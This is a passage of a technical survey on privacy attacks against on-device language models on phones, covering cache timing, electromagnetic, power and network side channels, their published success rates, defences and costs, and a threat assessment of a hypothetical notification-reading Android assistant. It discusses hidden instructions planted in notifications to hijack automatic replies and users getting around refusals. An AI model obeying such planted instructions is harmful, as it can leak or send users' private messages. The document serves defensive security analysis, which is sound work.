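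Cache attacks do work on phones. Lipp and colleagues ran them on a OnePlus One, an Alcatel One Touch Pop 2 and a Samsung Galaxy S6, none of them rooted (modified to give the user full control), using an app with no permissions. They detected taps and swipes and worked out the lengths of words typed on the touchscreen. A keyboard is an easier target than a language model because a spy program can detect a keypress by watching only a few lines of code, whereas a model's embedding table has tens of thousands of rows.

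The attack by Weiss and colleagues needs the spy and the model to run on the same core at the same time. Many PC processors allow this through simultaneous multithreading, which lets one core run two threads at once. Phone processors generally lack this feature, and *BackCache* (2023) lists three Arm designs common in mobile devices that do, the Cortex-A72, A75 and A76. A spy could still take turns with the model on such a core, but a turn usually lasts milliseconds and the lookup only microseconds. Other work would probably overwrite the traces before the spy's turn came.

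The larger caches that several cores share are hard to use instead. Weiss and colleagues tried a PC's last-level cache but couldn't check enough of it in the short time a lookup takes. Their attack as published therefore does not carry over to phones. A workaround may be possible, but it would be a new attack, and its success rate could differ.

Gao and colleagues' attack does not require a shared processor core, but the spy must be able to open the model file. Apps use Gemini Nano and Apple's built-in models through system interfaces, without access to the files. An app that downloads its own model normally keeps it in private storage, where other apps cannot read it. Bringing its own copy of the same model does not help the spy unless the operating system merges identical memory pages, because the two copies otherwise occupy different memory.

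A model might be open to this attack if the developer ships it inside the app's package, which ordinary Android apps can usually read, or if the user saves it in a shared folder. Packages are more likely to contain small models than multi-gigabyte ones, but a developer should check where the file is stored. This matters especially for models like Gemma 4 E2B, in which embeddings account for about 2.8 of the 5.1 billion parameters.

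Shared program code is easier to find on a phone. Lipp and colleagues point out that an app can map the same library file as its victim. Android's newer runtime also compiles apps into native code files, which apps can share in the same way. A spy app could use Flush+Reload to detect when a model's tokeniser runs. This would reveal the number of tokens in an answer and the time of each, but not the tokens themselves, because the app still could not observe the private lookup table.

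### Timers, speed and time in the background

Restricting precise clocks has not stopped cache attacks on Arm processors. Ordinary programs normally cannot read the most precise timer, a hardware cycle counter. *Comprehensive Evaluation of RSB and Spectre Vulnerability on Modern Processors* (2023) describes another timer that any program can use and that is precise enough to distinguish cache hits from misses. *An Attack on The Speculative Vectorization* (2023) reports making a clock on Apple's M2, a laptop and tablet chip, from a second thread that only counts. Some attacks need no clock. *PhotoFinish* (2026) presents a portable method of this kind and cites earlier ones for Arm processors and Apple's M1.

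Removing data from the cache is a bigger obstacle. Of the three phones that Lipp and colleagues attacked, only the Galaxy S6 let ordinary apps use the processor's flush instruction. On the others, the app had to push data out by loading other data, and the team compared more than 4,200 ways of doing so to find fast ones. The M2 experiment loaded 64 MB to replace everything in the cache. At 60 GB per second, that takes about a millisecond, which is far too slow to repeat for every row of a table.

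The size of the vocabulary adds to the problem. At 500 cycles per miss and 2.5 billion cycles per second, one read takes 0.2 microseconds, so checking 128,000 rows one after another takes about 26 milliseconds. The OnePlus 15 in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* generated a token every 18 milliseconds with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A single spy thread would fall behind and start to get the order of the tokens wrong. A newer processor can overlap several reads, and the spy could use more threads, but the extra threads would use more power and slow down the model.

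The spying app must also keep running while the user is in another app, which phones restrict more than PCs do. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, did this on an iPhone with an app that asked for no permissions and had a plausible reason to stay active in the background, such as playing audio. The app inferred what the user was doing from system-wide figures that iOS gives to every app, without touching the caches.

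On an iPhone 13 and an iPhone 14 with older versions of iOS, the method identified which of 100 apps was open with 98.1% accuracy and which of 100 websites the user visited with 96.7% accuracy, compared with 1% for guessing. In a smaller test on iOS 26.4.2, it was 82.0% accurate for apps and 96.5% for websites. Apple had already made some of these figures less precise and less frequent in response to earlier attacks. Xu and colleagues found 39 new ways to measure activity. When they left out every channel known from earlier iOS studies, accuracy on the older versions was still 95.0% for apps and 90.1% for websites.

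The method picks one activity from a list for which the attacker has recorded examples, so these results do not mean that an iPhone app can read a conversation with an assistant. An attacker could probably tell that someone has opened a particular chat app, and perhaps which feature they are using. That alone can be sensitive if the app is, say, for mental health.

Profiling is also awkward on Android. Weiss and colleagues' spy program had to query the same running model that it later attacked. Android's AICore service serves only the app on the screen, so a spy program would have to get the user to keep it open during profiling and then keep measuring from the background. If the model belongs to another app and has no interface for other apps, the spy program can't query it.

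Apps are isolated from each other's data, but they can still tell how busy the device is. *Shape and Substance* (2026) shows this for local models that read images on Linux computers. The models' processing time varied by up to tens of seconds depending on the input, and any program could see the difference in the overall processor load. To learn more about the content, the attacker needed counts of cache misses, which some Linux systems withhold from ordinary programs. Since version 8, Android has blocked ordinary apps from reading the file that reports overall load, but an app can still notice when its own work slows down.

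### Work on graphics and neural processors

Phones often run the heavy parts of a model on a graphics or neural processor, but the cache leak remains unless the software moves the embedding lookup there too. Nine of the ten PC programs left it on the main processor.

A spy program on the main processor may still notice that another processor is busy. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* cites an earlier finding that a model on the neural processor can use so much memory bandwidth that it slows the app on the screen. *EXAM* (2025) describes an attack on Apple's M-series chips based on how much of the system-level cache other work occupies. Occupancy can show that a large computation is running, but it does not reveal which row of a table is being read.

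From such signals, an attacker is most likely to learn the lengths of the prompt and the answer. *PAGE404* (2026) estimated both for Gemma 3 1B on an NVIDIA server chip by measuring delays as data moved between the memories of the main and graphics processors. The researchers could see where prefill and decoding began and ended, but they recorded only 20 prompts. On a phone that generates 20 tokens per second, three seconds of decoding would mean an answer of about 60 tokens. This might let the attacker distinguish a summary from a one-word reply, but it would not reveal the content of either.

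The closest experiment on a mobile graphics processor recovered a model's architecture, not a user's text. Kim and colleagues (2024) recorded how long each operation took on an Arm Mali-G52. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that Kim's group identified the architecture with 100% accuracy when the compiler settings were fixed, and with 97.2% accuracy when operation names were disguised. This architecture information is useful to someone who wants to copy a secret model, but it matters less for Gemini Nano 4, whose base models are public.

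Graphics measurements can, however, reveal what a user is doing. In *Side-channel Inference of User Activities in AR/VR Using GPU Profiling* (2025), an app on a virtual-reality headset started the headset's profiling tool, which kept recording after the app had closed. The researchers used the recordings to infer which apps the wearer used, which products they looked at in a shop and how many people were in a meeting. They had installed their app in developer mode, so the result is better evidence of what the measurements reveal than of how easily an attacker could get them.

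### Fixes and what they cost

Google has since closed part of this route on Android. Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025) describes a filter, developed with Arm, on the calls that apps can make to the driver of Mali graphics processors, which are in about 45% of Android devices. Ordinary apps keep the calls they need for graphics, so ordinary users are unaffected. Only developer tools and apps marked as debuggable can use the profiling calls, which lets developers still profile their own test versions.

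According to Android Open Source Project's *GPU syscall filtering*, the filter arrived with Android 16 QPR2, but each device maker has to list its own graphics driver's calls and apply the rule for its phones to have it. The Japanese version of the page, *GPU システムコール フィルタリング*, lists the Pixel 6 to Pixel 9 as having the filter. Google designed it mainly to keep attackers away from faults in the driver, and it has no effect on cache timing.

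Fixes for the cache attacks work at different points, and most of them stop only one kind of attack.

| Fix | What it stops | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load a private copy of the model instead of sharing the file in memory | Flush+Reload on the embedding table | 17% slower loading in llama.cpp; about 32% more memory when two or more copies run | Pages that the operating system merges because they are identical |
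| Let only approved programs share the model's memory | The same attack | Support in the operating system or inference software | Attacks that need no shared memory |
| Look up embeddings on the graphics processor | Spying on that lookup through the main processor's caches | Changes to the inference software | Detokenisation; attacks on the graphics processor's own cache |
| Rearrange the detokenisation table, or restart the model, from time to time | The use of old profiles | Restarts delay answers | An attacker who can profile the model again |
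| Turn off simultaneous multithreading | Prime+Probe on the level-1 cache from a second thread | 25–35% of performance on PCs that have it | Flush+Reload |
| Reserve part of the cache for the model | Attacks through that cache | Hardware or system support that consumer devices mostly lack | Other caches and overall timing |

On a phone, keeping the model file private is the obvious first step, because the developer only has to use the protection that app storage already provides. Loading a private copy into memory is less attractive, because when memory runs short, the system can drop parts of a private copy and read them again later less easily than it can with a shared file. The extra 32% rarely matters on a phone, since it applies only when several copies run.

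Moving the model into TrustZone, as *TZ-LLM* does to keep the weights secret, would not be enough to stop cache attacks. Lipp and colleagues observed cache activity inside TrustZone from an ordinary program outside it.

A more thorough fix would be to read the whole embedding table for every token and keep only the row the model needs, so that the pattern of reads no longer depends on the text. A table with 32,000 rows of 1,536 bytes is 49 MB, which takes 0.8 milliseconds to read at 60 GB per second. A 3-billion-parameter model in 4-bit form already needs about 28 milliseconds per token at that speed, so decoding would slow down by roughly 3%, or about 12% with 128,000 rows. These estimates are based on memory speed alone, and the extra reading would also use some battery. The detokenisation table, which is much smaller, would also have to be read in full for every token.

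## Electromagnetic, power and network side channels

Reading a whole table for every token hides which row the model uses, but the processor still has to calculate with that row's values, and its power draw and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with them. Someone with a probe or an antenna may be able to measure this variation without running any software on the phone.

### Why the signal depends on the data

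A digital circuit stores each bit as a high or low voltage. Switching a bit takes a small pulse of current, while leaving it unchanged takes almost none. If a register (a small store inside the processor) changes from 00001111 to 00001110, one bit switches. If it changes to 11110000, all eight do, and the chip draws more current at that moment. The current also creates a changing magnetic field, which a small wire loop nearby can pick up. A common approximation for the signal is

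$$P \approx a + b\cdot \mathrm{HD}(s_{\text{old}}, s_{\text{new}}) + \text{noise}$$

where HD is the number of bits that differ between the register's old and new contents, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the chip.

Two texts can therefore produce different signals even when the processor runs the same instructions for both. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* tests this on an FPGA, a programmable chip, with part of a Qwen model that keeps a running summary of the conversation. Although the chip read the summary in the same order every time, its power draw revealed which of four private conditions the conversation contained for 49 of 64 invented users. Random guessing would be right for about 16. The measurement was unusually easy because the chip ran at only 10 MHz and the researchers recorded its power draw thousands of times per user.

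### From a hidden state to a word

The step that turns the model's final vector $h$, its hidden state, into a score for each vocabulary token is a good target because it is long and the model repeats it for every token. With $W$ as the final matrix, all the scores together are

$$z = Wh$$

In Llama 3.2 1B, $h$ has 2,048 values and $W$ has 128,256 rows, so this step takes about 263 million multiplications. All the rows use the same $h$, so its values affect the signal repeatedly.

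An attacker who can estimate $h$ from the signal doesn't need to have seen the word before. If the model's weights are public, they can multiply their estimate $\hat{h}$ by $W$ and sort the scores to rank every token in the vocabulary. Only the direction of $\hat{h}$ affects the ranking, because doubling all its values just doubles every score.

Suppose $h$ has only two values, and the rows of $W$ are (2, 1) for "Sam", (2, −1) for "Pam" and (−1, 1) for "dinner". A true state of (1, 0.5) gives scores of 2.5, 1.5 and −0.5, so "Sam" ranks first. An estimate of (0.9, 0.2) gives the same order. An estimate of (0.9, −0.1) gives 1.7, 1.9 and −1.0, which puts "Pam" first and "Sam" second. An imperfect estimate can therefore still rank the right word near the top. If the app picks tokens at random, though, the word it writes may not be the one the model scored highest.

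### Recovering words on a Raspberry Pi

Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, used this step to recover words from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer. They ran the model on the main processor in the 4-bit Q4_K_M format, which here stores the final matrix at 6 bits. Each prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by one of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "depression". They recorded 2,415 electromagnetic traces per word, 120,750 in total, each covering the 22.5 milliseconds in which the processor multiplied $W$ by $h$ for the sensitive word.

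The researchers turned each trace into a spectrogram, an image that shows how strong each frequency is over time, and gave it to a neural network already trained on photographs. The network identified the word in 97.2% of test traces, compared with 2% for guessing. Networks that received the raw trace never exceeded 7%, so the result depends heavily on how the attacker processes the signal. Most of the useful information was below 150 MHz in the middle third of the recording, when the processor was doing the multiplications.

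In a second attack, a neural network estimated all 2,048 values of $h$, and the researchers used $W$ to rank the full vocabulary. The correct token ranked first in 94.3% of test traces for the 50 words used in training. The test was narrower than a full-vocabulary ranking suggests. With one fixed prompt, a given word always produces the same hidden state, so the network had only 50 different vectors to learn.

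The second attack also needed more training data.

| Traces per word | Choosing among 50 words | Ranking all 128,256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.1% | 0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 0% |
| 500 | 93.8% | 64.6% |
| 1,000 | 96.4% | 89.9% |
| 2,000 | 97.2% | 94.3% |

The training set as described has only about 1,690 traces per word, so the last row probably includes validation traces. An attacker who only wants to detect 50 particular words could reach 89% accuracy with 12,500 traces in total.

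### Words left out of training

The team also tested the full-vocabulary attack on 25 words absent from the training data. At first the right token was among the top 100 for only 11.8% of traces, with a median rank of 1,327. Hidden states for different words are similar (their average cosine similarity is about 0.6), and the network had mostly learned what they share. Subtracting the average hidden state before training raised the top-100 rate to 28.7% and improved the median rank to 443. Training the network to rank the right token above every other token in the vocabulary, with an extra penalty for the closest wrong answer, brought the rate to 67.0% and the median rank to 54.

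With the best method, however, the right token was never in the top five. A median rank just above 50 suggests that the 50 training words may fill the first 50 or so places regardless of the trace. An attacker could then exclude them and find the right word close to the top. But any health-related word might also rank just below the training words, even with an unrelated trace. Ranking each unseen word using another word's trace would show how much of the 67% comes from the signal.

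Even a list of 100 candidates would be useful if the signal really produced it, because it would rule out more than 99.9% of the vocabulary. A language model could then pick the candidates that form a sensible sentence, much as language models turned ambiguous readings into text in the cache attacks on PCs. Alhalawani and colleagues did not try this on running text.

The simpler 50-word attack has no "none of these" option, so it assigned medical words missing from its training data to the wrong word, often with high confidence. An attacker could learn from this that someone was discussing their health, but might be misled about the illness.

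### Recovering the prompt

The hidden state also carries information about the prompt, because the model computes it from all the earlier text. Alhalawani and colleagues trained another language model, T5, to reconstruct the prompt from a hidden state. They generated almost 2.7 million training pairs without a probe, by running the public Llama model on ordinary text.

Prompts recovered from 1,024 hidden states, which were estimated from electromagnetic traces, contained the sensitive word 88.7% of the time and had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the real prompts. Some errors were close, such as "influen" for "influenza", while others changed the meaning, such as "sleep" for "sadness".

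These prompts were much easier to recover than a typical user's. They differed only in the sensitive word, and the hidden state was measured when the model was about to write that word. Even a system that always guessed "say hello and a word" would probably score well on similarity. The result shows that one hidden state can reveal a keyword and a simple instruction. Recovering a long email would be far harder, since a single state of 2,048 values has to summarise all of it.

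### What changes on a sealed phone

The Raspberry Pi setup removed most of the difficulties an attacker would face on a phone. The probe sat against the underside of a bare circuit board, directly over the processor. The researchers fixed the clock at 1,500 MHz, and an electrical timing signal marked the start and end of the multiplication. They say a real attacker would not have this signal, but they used it to isolate both the training and test traces. In the attack they describe, the attacker trains on a reference device and then measures a different one. However, the test traces came from the same collection as the training traces, so the 97.2% result does not show how well the attack transfers to another device.

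The best evidence about phones comes from an attack on digital signatures. In *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks*, Oberhansl, Schink and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the secret 521-bit number that a program uses to create a signature. Random guessing would get about 260 of those bits right. They measured electromagnetic emissions from a Raspberry Pi 4, then from a Fairphone 4 with a Snapdragon 750G processor.

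| Device and software | Conditions | Bits recovered, of 521 |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4, Linux | Metal lid removed | 496–517 |
| Fairphone 4, Linux | Phone opened, chip exposed, program fixed to one core | 505 and 517 |
| Fairphone 4, Android | Phone opened, chip exposed, Android chooses the core and clock speed | 387 and 416 |

The phone's hardware alone barely weakened the attack, but Android's normal behaviour made it harder. The operating system moved the work between two kinds of processor core and changed their speed. The researchers could find the operation on the expected core at the expected speed in only 57 of 100 traces. Interference of unknown origin also hid parts of most usable traces. Collecting the two million training traces took five days, compared with less than one day under Linux. Too many errors remained for existing methods to recover the signing key. Such errors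 might matter less when recovering text, because an attacker can fill some gaps from context.

A varying clock speed is only a partial defence. On both devices, the useful frequencies changed in proportion to the clock speed, so an attacker can adjust the analysis if the speed is steady during the measurement. This may be harder with a language model. The Fairphone's cores mostly ran below 800 MHz because a signature is a short task, but generating an answer keeps the processor busy, which is likely to raise its speed until heat forces it down again.

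The phone's casing was a much bigger obstacle. Metal lids over the chip blocked almost all the frequencies the attack needed, and the touchscreen and outer casing blocked them completely. Earlier researchers had read similar signals through the casings of two phones from 2016 and 2018. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) describes an even older experiment that recovered a key from a mobile device three metres away. Oberhansl and colleagues say that attacking a modern phone while leaving it intact is an open problem.

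An attacker who wants a signing key can steal a phone, open it and take measurements while making it sign repeatedly. But to recover a user's text, the attacker has to measure while the user is typing to the assistant, and the phone may process that text only once. The user would also notice if the phone had been taken apart. If the attacker has the phone unlocked, they can read the messages on it without using a side channel.

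The screen may be an easier target than the processor. Oberhansl and colleagues cite recent work that used electromagnetic signals to study what a Google Pixel 9 and a Samsung Galaxy S25 were displaying. If such an attack can recover text, it can recover an assistant's answer from the screen regardless of which chip ran the model.

### Graphics and neural processors

A neural processor carries out many multiplications at once, so their signals overlap. No published experiment appears to have recovered a language model's text from a phone's neural processor, but results from graphics processors suggest that overlap alone doesn't prevent leaks.

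In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) measured the graphics processor of a Jetson Orin Nano, a development board. They added up the expected signals of calculations that ran together and used the same weight. This let them recover all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network, although they had to choose the network's inputs. Combining several moments in each trace reduced the number of traces needed for one weight to about 10,000. The final step of a language model also uses each value of $h$ many times, which might help an attacker in the same way.

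Horvath and colleagues also placed an antenna near a desktop RTX 4090 graphics card running Llama 3.2 1B. The signal clearly showed how many tokens the model generated. A statistical test on 50,000 traces distinguished a fixed input from random ones, but the card was processing 32 copies of the input at once, and they did not recover any text. They detected signs of individual weights from a metre away, through glass, using two million traces and assuming they already knew the seven neighbouring weights. They say exploiting this is not yet practical. A phone uses far less power than a desktop card and normally processes one request at a time, so its signal should be weaker.

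### Power, charging and battery readings

No published study appears to have recovered a language model's text from a phone's power draw, charging current or battery readings. In the closest phone experiment, *Wireless Charging Power Side-Channel Attacks* (La Cour, Afridi and Suh, 2021) measured the current that a wireless charger drew while iPhones and Android phones loaded 20 popular web pages. The current was enough to identify which page was loading, and a wired USB charger leaked about as much. An attacker could therefore use a tampered public charger to spy on a phone without opening the phone or needing any permission on it.

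Very little leaked when the battery was low. A low battery probably takes nearly all the current the charger can supply, so the phone's own activity hardly changes the total drawn.

Text is hard to recover from charging current because the phone's power circuits smooth out rapid changes. The multiplication that Alhalawani and colleagues measured took 22.5 milliseconds and leaked information through differences lasting a tiny fraction of that time. Battery readings available to software are slower still. If a phone updates its reading four times a second and the model generates 20 tokens per second, each reading is an average across five tokens. An attacker might still see when the assistant is working and for how long, and so roughly estimate the length of the answer.

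Measurements on computers also recover general properties but no text. *Energon* (2025) worked out the structure of a language model from a laptop graphics chip's own power readings, which any ordinary program can access. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* used power readings taken every 20 milliseconds from an A100 server chip to estimate a writer's age with an average error of 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. Each estimate took more than five minutes of repeated requests, and the model used different expert blocks for different users. Most phone models do not have expert blocks.

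### Shielding, shuffling and masking

Metal shielding is the most practical physical defence, and many phones already have some over their main chips. It adds material and cost, and the designer has to let heat out and leave the phone's antennas clear. The Fairphone's shielding lids made the attack fail, but *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* describes a key-recovery experiment in which a shielding plate only raised the number of traces needed from 170 to 276. Shielding also does little against someone who can open the phone and remove the shield.

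Alhalawani and colleagues suggest two software defences but did not build them or measure their overhead. One is shuffling, which carries out the multiplications in a random order so that the same moment in two traces no longer corresponds to the same calculation. It needs random numbers, and reading the weights out of order could slow memory access. Shuffling only the rows of $W$ may not be enough, because each row still uses the values of $h$ in the same order.

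Masking splits the secret into random parts. For each token, the phone could pick a random vector $m$ and compute

$$Wh = W(h-m) + Wm$$

Neither product on its own depends predictably on $h$ if the random values are chosen suitably. But the phone must multiply twice, which on the Raspberry Pi could add up to 22.5 milliseconds per token. Protecting only this step would also leave the earlier layers exposed, which compute $h$ and contain operations that cannot be split so simply, as well as the final scores, which reveal the likely word once the phone adds the parts together. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey that found masking too demanding for microcontrollers. Phones have more computing power, but masking a whole language model would probably still slow it noticeably.

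Partial software fixes can also fail. Developers of the encryption library libgcrypt had changed its code to reduce the leak, but Oberhansl and colleagues still exploited it to recover 207 to 235 of 255 secret bits on the Raspberry Pi 4. A developer who adds shuffling or masking should therefore have the finished phone measured for leaks.

### Network traffic when a server helps

If the phone sends a request to a server, an observer on the same Wi-Fi network or at the internet provider can record the encrypted traffic. Encryption hides the words, but an encrypted message is usually longer than the original by a fixed amount. Many servers send an answer one token at a time, so the packet sizes reveal the length of each token, and the gaps between packets show how quickly the model produced the tokens.

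In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether network traffic can reveal the topic of a conversation with a cloud model. They sent 28 models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal and 11,716 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers on the traffic. For 17 of the models, they project that an observer could find a fifth of the conversations on this topic with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about it.

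The data do not fully support that projection. Even with no false alarms among 11,716 unrelated questions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.026%. At that rate, if one conversation in 10,000 were relevant, only about 7% of the flagged conversations would be about money laundering. The traffic clearly reveals something about the topic, but the test is too small to show that an observer could reliably pick out rare conversations.

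Traffic from Google's models was harder to classify, which matters for Android assistants that use Google's servers. The best attack scored 83.5% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and over 99% on the most exposed models, measured as the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing gives about 50%. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, which hides the length of each one. These are older models, and several companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, have since added defences.

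In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole conversations from medical and legal applications, some of which already had defences. Their attacker first uses the same application to collect examples of conversations and their traffic. A language model then writes a conversation that fits the victim's traffic and resembles the closest examples. On average, the attack recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation. Zhang and colleagues count a recovery as successful if it has at least 50% semantic similarity to the original, so a successful recovery may have the right subject but the wrong details. The attack should work less well on a general phone assistant, where the attacker can't assume that every conversation is about medicine or law.

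Fully local inference removes this channel because no packets carry the prompt or the answer. An observer can still see later network traffic, such as when the assistant searches the web or the user sends the finished message. If the assistant uses both the phone and a server, the observer can also see when it sends a request to the server, which may suggest that the request was difficult.

McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences on GPT-4o-mini, which was unusually hard to protect.

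| Defence | Classifier's score without and with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add random padding to each packet | 97.5% and 92.9% | Some extra data |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% and 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Insert fake packets | 98.1% and 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

For most of the other models they tested, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate would hide more than any of these defences, but it uses extra data and can delay the answer. For a short summary or rewritten message, McDonald and Bar Or's results suggest that it would be simpler to send the whole answer at once, padded to one of a few standard sizes. The user would then see nothing until the answer was complete, which would take about two seconds for 100 tokens at 50 tokens per second.

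## Assessing one phone assistant against all three attacks

Suppose a developer offers an Android app that reads a user's notifications and drafts replies to them. The app is hypothetical. No published study appears to have tried all three kinds of attack on anything like it, so each estimate has to come from the nearest device and model that someone has tested. The assessment assumes the following:

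- **Model:** 3 billion parameters in a 4-bit format, derived from a model whose weights anyone can download. All inference happens on the phone.
- **Adapter:** a LoRA adapter with about 30 million weights. The phone trains it overnight, in several passes, on 5,000 messages that the user sent or received, and keeps it as a separate 16-bit file.
- **Storage:** the base model and the adapter are in the app's private storage.
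- **Input:** the assistant reads every notification, whichever app posted it.
- **Actions:** the user normally taps to send a draft, but has switched on automatic replies while driving.
- **Interface:** other apps on the phone can ask the model to continue or score a text, and they get back the probability of every token.
- **Hardware:** the phone is recent and unmodified. Each processor core runs one thread at a time, and the main processor does the embedding lookup.

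The open interface is a careless choice, but a plausible one for a developer who wants other apps to use the model.

### What each attacker could do

**A sender of messages** only has to write a hidden instruction to try this attack. The nearest evidence is the 15% to 82% success rate in Deivasigamani and colleagues' test on Android phones, but those models had at least ten times as many parameters as this one. A smaller model may be worse at recognising that an instruction comes from a stranger, but may also be worse at carrying it out, so the range is only a rough guide. The attack does much less harm when the user has to approve each reply, because the instruction can then change only a draft or a summary.

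Automatic replies also let the sender query the model and attempt verbatim extraction. For example, the sender could write the opening of a message the user has probably sent, such as "My account number is", and see whether the reply completes it. The high rates that Kapelinski and Kreutz measured were for planted secrets, many of them repeated often in the training data. For real details that occurred at most three times, a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model completed 5% of those from its training emails and 3% of comparable ones from other emails. A sender who tries to extract rarely mentioned details would therefore mostly get guesses. The user's home address is more exposed because they may have sent it dozens of times.

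**A malicious app on the phone** can do the same by posting a notification that looks like a message. It can also use the open interface for membership inference, comparing the adapted model's probabilities with those of the public base model. In Chen and colleagues' tests on eleven data sets, such comparisons identified an average of 14.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. At those rates, about 94% of the messages flagged as members would be correctly identified if half of the attacker's candidates were in the training data, but only about 13% would be if one in 100 were. The attacker also needs the exact wording of each candidate, and an app that already has the user's conversation gains little by confirming that the adapter was trained on it.

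The same app probably can't read the conversation through the processor's caches. The attack by Gao and colleagues needs access to the model file, which private storage prevents. The attack by Weiss and colleagues needs a way to query the running model, which the open interface provides, but it also needs a core that runs two threads at once, which this phone's processor lacks. The app could still detect when the assistant is working and roughly estimate the length of a reply.

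**Someone who obtains the adapter file**, perhaps from an unencrypted backup, can run membership inference and extraction on their own computer. Unlimited queries may not help much with extraction. When Kapelinski and Kreutz sampled up to 100 answers per secret from a 1-billion-parameter model, they recovered 30 of 100 secrets, about as many as they got from the model's single most likely answer. The phone's owner can also try to get around the model's refusals, which would often work. Doing so breaks the developer's rules but does not expose the user's messages.

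**A person nearby with an antenna** has to take measurements while the assistant is writing. Alhalawani and colleagues recognised 97.2% of 50 prepared words on a Raspberry Pi, always using the same prompt. Real notifications vary, and the model's hidden state depends on the surrounding text as well as on the word. The average cosine similarity between hidden states was 0.82 for the same word in differently phrased prompts, only slightly higher than the 0.71 for different words in the same prompt. The personal adapter would also change the hidden states, and the attacker's practice phone would not have it. Alhalawani and colleagues suggest that an attacker could find the right moment by matching patterns in the signal, and allow for changing conditions by profiling over several sessions, but they tested neither. A modern phone's casing would probably block the signal anyway.

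**A network observer** learns nothing from the model's inference, because inference sends no traffic. The observer might still see that the phone answers messages within seconds and guess that automatic replies are on.

### The attacks side by side

The percentages in this table measure different things, so readers cannot use them to rank the attacks. Both membership inference results are for Min-k on models fine-tuned on Wikipedia text.

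| | Membership inference on the adapter | Instruction hidden in a notification | Cache attack on the embedding lookup | Cache attack on detokenisation | Electromagnetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest study | Arkhmammadova and colleagues | Deivasigamani and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Weiss and colleagues | Alhalawani and colleagues |
| What the attacker learns or changes | Whether a known text was in the training data | What the assistant writes or does | The reply and many of the prompt's words | The gist of the reply | Which word from a prepared list the model wrote |
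| Access | Token probabilities | A way to put text in a notification | A program that can open the model file | A program on the same core as the model | A probe on the bare circuit board |
| Preparation | Exact candidate texts and a threshold | Writing the instruction | Training two language models on artificial recordings | 250 unusual or about 7,650 ordinary queries, and training language models | At least 250 recordings per word for 89% accuracy |
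| Best result | 75.4% of members caught at 1% false positives | 82% of trials | 99.6% character similarity for replies | 95.9% of computer-code answers judged equivalent | 97.2% accuracy among 50 words |
| Least favourable tested result | 2.3% of members caught at 1% false positives | 15% of trials | 32.2% character similarity for long prompts; no recovery when the graphics processor did the lookup | 25.5% of reply openings judged equivalent | For words outside the list, the right word never in the top five |
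| Device tested | No phone; models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters | Android phones, with the models running elsewhere | Intel desktop PCs | Intel laptops and a desktop PC | Raspberry Pi 5 |
| Point of failure on the assumed phone | The attacker lacks the exact text | The user has to approve the action | Other apps cannot open the model file | Each core runs only one thread | The casing blocks the signal |

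The hidden instruction is the most urgent problem for this assistant because the attacker has everything they need when automatic replies are on. Extraction and membership inference come next. Both require some knowledge of the user's messages, and membership inference also requires a malicious app or a copy of the adapter. The side-channel attacks come last because each requires something this phone doesn't provide. This order reflects feasibility rather than potential damage. If the embedding attack worked, it would reveal far more of the user's conversation than a membership test.

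### How the order changes

Removing the adapter takes the user's messages out of the model's weights. Membership inference could then reveal only what was in the base model's training data, and it mostly fails on that data. It would pose less risk to this user than the side channels, and hidden instructions would remain the greatest risk. The electromagnetic attack might become slightly easier, because the attacker could practise on a phone with exactly the same model.

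If the interface stops returning token probabilities, extraction becomes a bigger concern than membership inference. Extraction would work as before because it doesn't use the probabilities. For membership inference, an app could still estimate the probabilities from repeated requests, but this could take hours for a single message. Anyone with a copy of the adapter could calculate them directly.

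Turning off automatic replies makes the largest difference. A hidden instruction could still produce a misleading summary or an odd draft, but the user would see it before anything left the phone. Senders could also no longer query the model. A user who approves drafts without reading them would lose much of this protection. The side channels would not change, because the model would still read every notification and write a draft. The open interface would become the most urgent problem, and a malicious app the most likely attacker.

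### Countermeasures across the three attacks

Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that defence research and attack research focus on different threats. About a third of the attack papers in their review concern adversarial inputs, but none of the defence papers do. Half of the defence papers cover protecting the developer's intellectual property, while about a quarter of the attack papers cover threats to it. A developer looking to secure an on-device model will therefore mostly find methods for protecting the model from its users, which may do little to protect the user's messages.

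| Countermeasure | Membership inference and extraction | Adversarial inputs | Side channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | Limits both if $\varepsilon$ is small | Does not stop hidden instructions | No protection |
| AWQ or GPTQ instead of Q4_K_M | Can reduce extraction if the developer merges the adapter first; effect on membership unclear | Can make refusals more or less frequent | No protection |
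| Input filter | Little effect | Blocks many openly harmful requests; probably misses hidden instructions | Can add another leak |
| Protected execution | Protects the adapter file but not the interface | No effect on what the model reads | Prevents some attacks on shared memory |
| Hiding token probabilities | Slows membership inference; extraction still works | Makes some searches harder | No protection |

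**Differentially private training** is the only one of the five with a formal guarantee against membership inference, which holds even if the attacker has a copy of the adapter. It would also reduce how much of the user's old messages a hijacked automatic reply could reproduce. However, the model would still follow a hidden instruction to send something from the notifications it had just read.

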